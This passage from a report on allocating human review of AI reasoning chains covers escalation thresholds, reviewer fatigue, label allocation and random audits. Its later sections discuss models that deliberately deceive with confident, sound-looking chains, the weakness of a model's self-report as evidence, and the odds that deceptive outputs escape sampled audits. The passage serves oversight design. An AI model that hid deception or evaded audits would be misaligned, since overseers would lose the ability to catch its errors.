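| Test | Labelled pairs | Typical share escalated | Chance of losing more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 96 | 6% | 44% |
| Simple | 384 | 5% | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 96 | 32% | 5.2% |
| Pessimistic | 384 | 13% | 2.9% |

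More labels reduced both escalation and the chance of a large loss under the pessimistic test. More labels didn't help the simple test, which picks the threshold that uses up the whole tolerance and so exceeds it about half the time. Choosing separate thresholds for the two kinds of pairs in the sample, one much harder than the other, cut the chance of a large loss to 0.6% with 96 labels.

These simulations reuse one pool of questions, but a live test on two new sets of pairs gave similar results. JEV was much weaker there, with 76% accuracy against GPT-6's 90%. The pessimistic test therefore set strict thresholds, and the system escalated 74% of the pairs and matched GPT-6's accuracy. The method preserves accuracy when the cheap judge is poor, but it loses most of the savings.

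The formula has a weakness when the sample contains no differences, because s is then zero and the pessimistic estimate equals the average. Both thresholds in the live test passed this way, on 100 pairs each. But a true loss rate of 3% would produce 100 pairs without a loss about 5% of the time, so the labels did not rule out a loss above two points.

For human review, a user can apply an exact version of the same idea to chains that score above a threshold. To be 95% confident that at most 2.5% of them are wrong, the user needs about 119 labelled chains with no errors, or about 190 if one is wrong. The user must choose the threshold before seeing these labels, because testing many thresholds on the same labels will eventually find one that passes by luck. The 2.5% limit also applies only to the average risk, so the group can include chains with a 10% risk, which the escalation rule would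 send to a reviewer.

### When valid results are rare

In research, the usual default is the opposite. Nobody acts on an unreviewed proof of an open problem, and most candidates are wrong, so a checker's job is to discard enough of them that experts can review the rest. Nie and colleagues measure the remaining work by the number of candidates that experts review for each valid one they find:

1 + (1 − p) × (miss rate) / (p × (1 − false rejection rate))

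Here p is the share of candidates that are valid. If 5% are valid, experts without a checker review 20 candidates for each valid one. With a checker that rejects 5% of valid candidates, the formula simplifies to 1 + 20 × (miss rate). On the research-level problems in FirstProof-Eval, a vote of 16 judgments had a miss rate of 64%, so experts would review about 14 candidates for each valid one. OSVerify, which proposes specific errors and then validates each one, had a miss rate of 42%, which reduces the number to about 9. If only 1% of candidates were valid, experts would review about 68 with the vote and 45 with OSVerify.

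The formula also shows what experts gain by accepting more false rejections. These are OSVerify's results on the same problems, with 5% of candidates valid:

| Limit on valid solutions rejected | Flawed solutions missed | Reviews per valid result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10.4 |
| 5% | 42% | 9.4 |
| 10% | 39% | 9.3 |

Relaxing the limit from 5% to 10% is a poor trade because it saves only a tenth of a review per valid result and could double the number of valid results lost. Tightening it from 5% to 0% adds one review, which might be worthwhile if each valid result is valuable. But these rates come from only 35 valid solutions, and the miss rate at the 0% limit varied widely across resamples of the data.

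A candidate that passes OSVerify in this example still has an 89% chance of being flawed. Reviewing it makes sense if a valid result is worth more than 9.4 reviews.

### Reviewers with limited attention

The calculations so far assume that a user can always get another review at the same cost and quality, but reviewers have limited time and become less careful as they tire. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying code, of which 83 were risky enough to need approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer caught every risky action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one fell by 2 percentage points with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%.

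| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share to escalate | Risky actions that get through at that share | If everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything let more risky actions through than escalating about two-thirds. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of real people.

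The right amount of review also depends on the order of the reviews. In the simulation, an unnecessary review does harm only by tiring the reviewer before a riskier action arrives. If the reviewer could start with the riskiest actions, extra reviews at the end would never make things worse, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of risky actions, while those that skip review are never caught. Reviewers can sort a batch of finished reasoning chains this way, but not the actions of an agent that is waiting for permission.

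The best order for reviewing such a batch is by benefit per hour of review, highest first. That benefit is the risk of an error, times the loss it would cause, times the share of errors that reviewers catch, divided by the hours the review takes. If reviewers catch every error, checking a chain with a 4% risk of a $2,000 error is worth $80 an hour if it takes one hour. Checking a chain with a 30% risk of a $500 error is worth $50 an hour if it takes three hours, so that chain should come second despite its much higher risk.

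The same people may also have to label chains for audits. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a fixed number of human labels among many tasks whose averages someone wants to estimate. The classical answer is to give each task labels in proportion to

√(importance × variance / cost per label)

For instance, if half of a model's proofs and a tenth of its calculations contain errors, and both matter equally and cost the same to label, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so five-eighths of the labels should go to proofs. Ye and colleagues use the variance that remains after accounting for the AI's predictions, and estimate it as the labels come in. Dividing labels unequally saves little unless the tasks differ a lot. Compared with equal division, their method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels on artificial data but only 4.5%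 fewer on a real survey.

Better models do not necessarily make review easier. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that reviewers check less when errors are rare, and so miss a larger share of them. The number of errors that get through is

(number of outputs) × (error rate) × (share of errors that reviewers miss)

If a model's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but the number of outputs grows from 1,000 to 3,000 and reviewers miss 40% of errors instead of 20%, the number of undetected errors rises from 4 to 12. These figures are illustrative, but there is evidence that time pressure makes review worse. Naito cites research which found that when patent examiners had fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted had lower average validity.

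Hiring more reviewers may only delay overload. If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. Naito's growth rates are assumptions, and the argument applies to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents and scientific publishing. A company that runs its own model can generate fewer chains when its reviewers fall behind.

Making each review easier may also help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people examined AI outputs more carefully when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A reviewer who receives a specific claim to check will probably do better than one who receives 500 steps and a request for approval. The same work notes, however, that nearly all its evidence about human oversight predates agents that work on long tasks.

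### Whether a low estimate should reduce oversight

The argument for giving chains with low estimated risk less review is that reviewers have limited time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chains are flawed and reviewers can examine 100. If they pick chains at random, they will see about 5 of the flawed ones. If they pick the 100 with the highest estimated risk, and that group contains half of the flawed chains, they will see 25. Ignoring the estimates would move reviewers from riskier chains to safer ones without adding any review.

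Critics can object that the estimates cover honest mistakes and not deliberate deception. The errors in the labelled chains used to calibrate a checker or probe are nearly all slips and misunderstandings. A model that set out to mislead its users would write a chain that looks sound and state high confidence in it. If deceptive chains pass a checker as often as sound ones do, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a pass doesn't change the odds that a chain is deceptive rather than sound.

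For illustration, a chain might have a 0.5% risk of an honest mistake after all the checks and a 0.1% risk of deception that the checks cannot lower. If an error would cost $2,000, the total risk of 0.6% is still far below the 2.5% threshold for review. If an error would cost $1 million, the risk of deception alone adds an expected loss of $1,000, which is twenty times the cost of a review. The objection is therefore strongest when the stakes are high. It makes little difference to the review of outputs whose errors are reversible and cost little, unless deception is much more common than this.

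A second objection is that a model's own report is weak evidence about the model. Stated confidence partly reflects how committed a model is to its answer, and models are worse at finding errors in their own answers than in those of others. The report is even weaker evidence when the concern is deception, because it comes from the system under suspicion. Anthropic wants the visible reasoning of its Claude models to reflect the reasoning that actually drives their behaviour (*Claude's Constitution*, 2026). A chain that met this standard would be much better evidence. But Anthropic also acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document, so a user cannot assume that a given chain meets the standard.

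A model's reported doubt is safer to act on than its reported confidence, because acting on doubt leads to at most one unnecessary review. A cautious user can therefore let a model's own estimate increase the amount of review but never reduce it. This means reviewing some outputs unnecessarily, since models' confidence is somewhat informative, but the user can avoid part of that extra review by using estimates from other sources.

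### Minimum review and random audits

A reasonable compromise is to let the stakes set a minimum amount of review and to use estimates only to decide how much more an output gets. The escalation rule supports such a minimum. If a review costs $50 and an error would cost $1 million, the rule calls for review whenever the probability of error exceeds 0.005%. Someone would have to check about 60,000 comparable chains without finding an error to show with 95% confidence that the risk is that low. Hardly anyone has such evidence, so no realistic estimate could justify skipping the review.

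High stakes can also justify more than one review. If the risk is 0.1% and each reviewer independently catches half of the remaining errors, the first review is worth $500, the second $250, the third $125 and the fourth about $63. A fifth would be worth about $31, less than its cost. Reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so later reviews are worth less than these figures unless the reviewers work in different ways.

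The minimum amount of review should be especially high when a chain ends in a drastic recommendation. Suppose an agent can recommend wiping a company's servers to stop an intrusion, and that wiping them is the right response in one in 1,000 incidents. If the agent recommends it in 90% of the incidents where wiping is right and 1% of those where it is wrong, only about 8% of its recommendations to wipe the servers are correct. Drastic recommendations like this are rarely right and mistakes are hard to undo, even though each chain may look plausible and the agent's overall error rate may be low.

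Anthropic's constitution likewise tells Claude to consider how severe and reversible a harm is, along with its probability. It allows that some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one user in a million could misuse them. That passage is about misuse, not reasoning errors, but the escalation rule follows the same logic. A large enough possible loss justifies caution even when its probability is very small.

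Random audits cover the outputs that seem safe. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a US food benefits program in which AI flags some cases for correction and staff can also review the rest in the ordinary way. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors with AI flags alone, and 25 met it with ordinary review added. Ordinary review can also find types of error that the AI cannot detect.

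Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine random audits with a threshold that adjusts itself. An auditor checks every output with confidence below the threshold and a random share of those above it. The user chooses what share of all errors may escape. With a random share of 5%, a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, the threshold changes as follows:

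- An error found among the confident outputs raises the threshold by 0.17. Such an error had only a 5% chance of coming to light, so it stands for about 20 errors, most of which escaped.
- An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001, because the auditor caught an error that the system might have afforded to miss.
- An audit that finds no error leaves it unchanged.

Over time, the expected share of errors that escape review approaches the target. This holds without calibration, and even if the model changes its errors and stated confidence in response to earlier audits. This partly addresses the objection about deception, because a model cannot avoid a random audit by claiming to be confident.

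The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The gap between the actual share of escaped errors and the target is at most

(1/step size + 1/random share) / (number of errors)

With the settings above, this is 120 divided by the number of errors. Reducing the gap to 10 percentage points takes 1,200 errors, or 60,000 outputs at a 2% error rate. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that their main methods may give weak guarantees when errors are rare. They assume that auditors recognise every error they see, which is least likely when a model has tried to hide the error. The method also counts all errors equally, so a catastrophic one could be among the 10% that escape.

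Random audits are better at revealing a pattern than at stopping a single act. If reviewers have time for 100 of 1,000 chains and choose the 80 riskiest plus a random 20 of the other 920, a deceptive chain that looks safe has a 98% chance of escaping review. If a model produces 100 such chains, the chance that reviewers see at least one is 89%. An organisation can rely on this if it can survive the first few errors. Otherwise, it should set its minimum level of review so that a person checks every output of that kind.

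Review beyond the minimum can be allocated according to the estimated probability of error, provided the estimates do not come only from the model that wrote the chain. One option is to use a calibrated checker from a different developer. The random audits provide fresh labels for measuring how often that checker passes a flawed chain.
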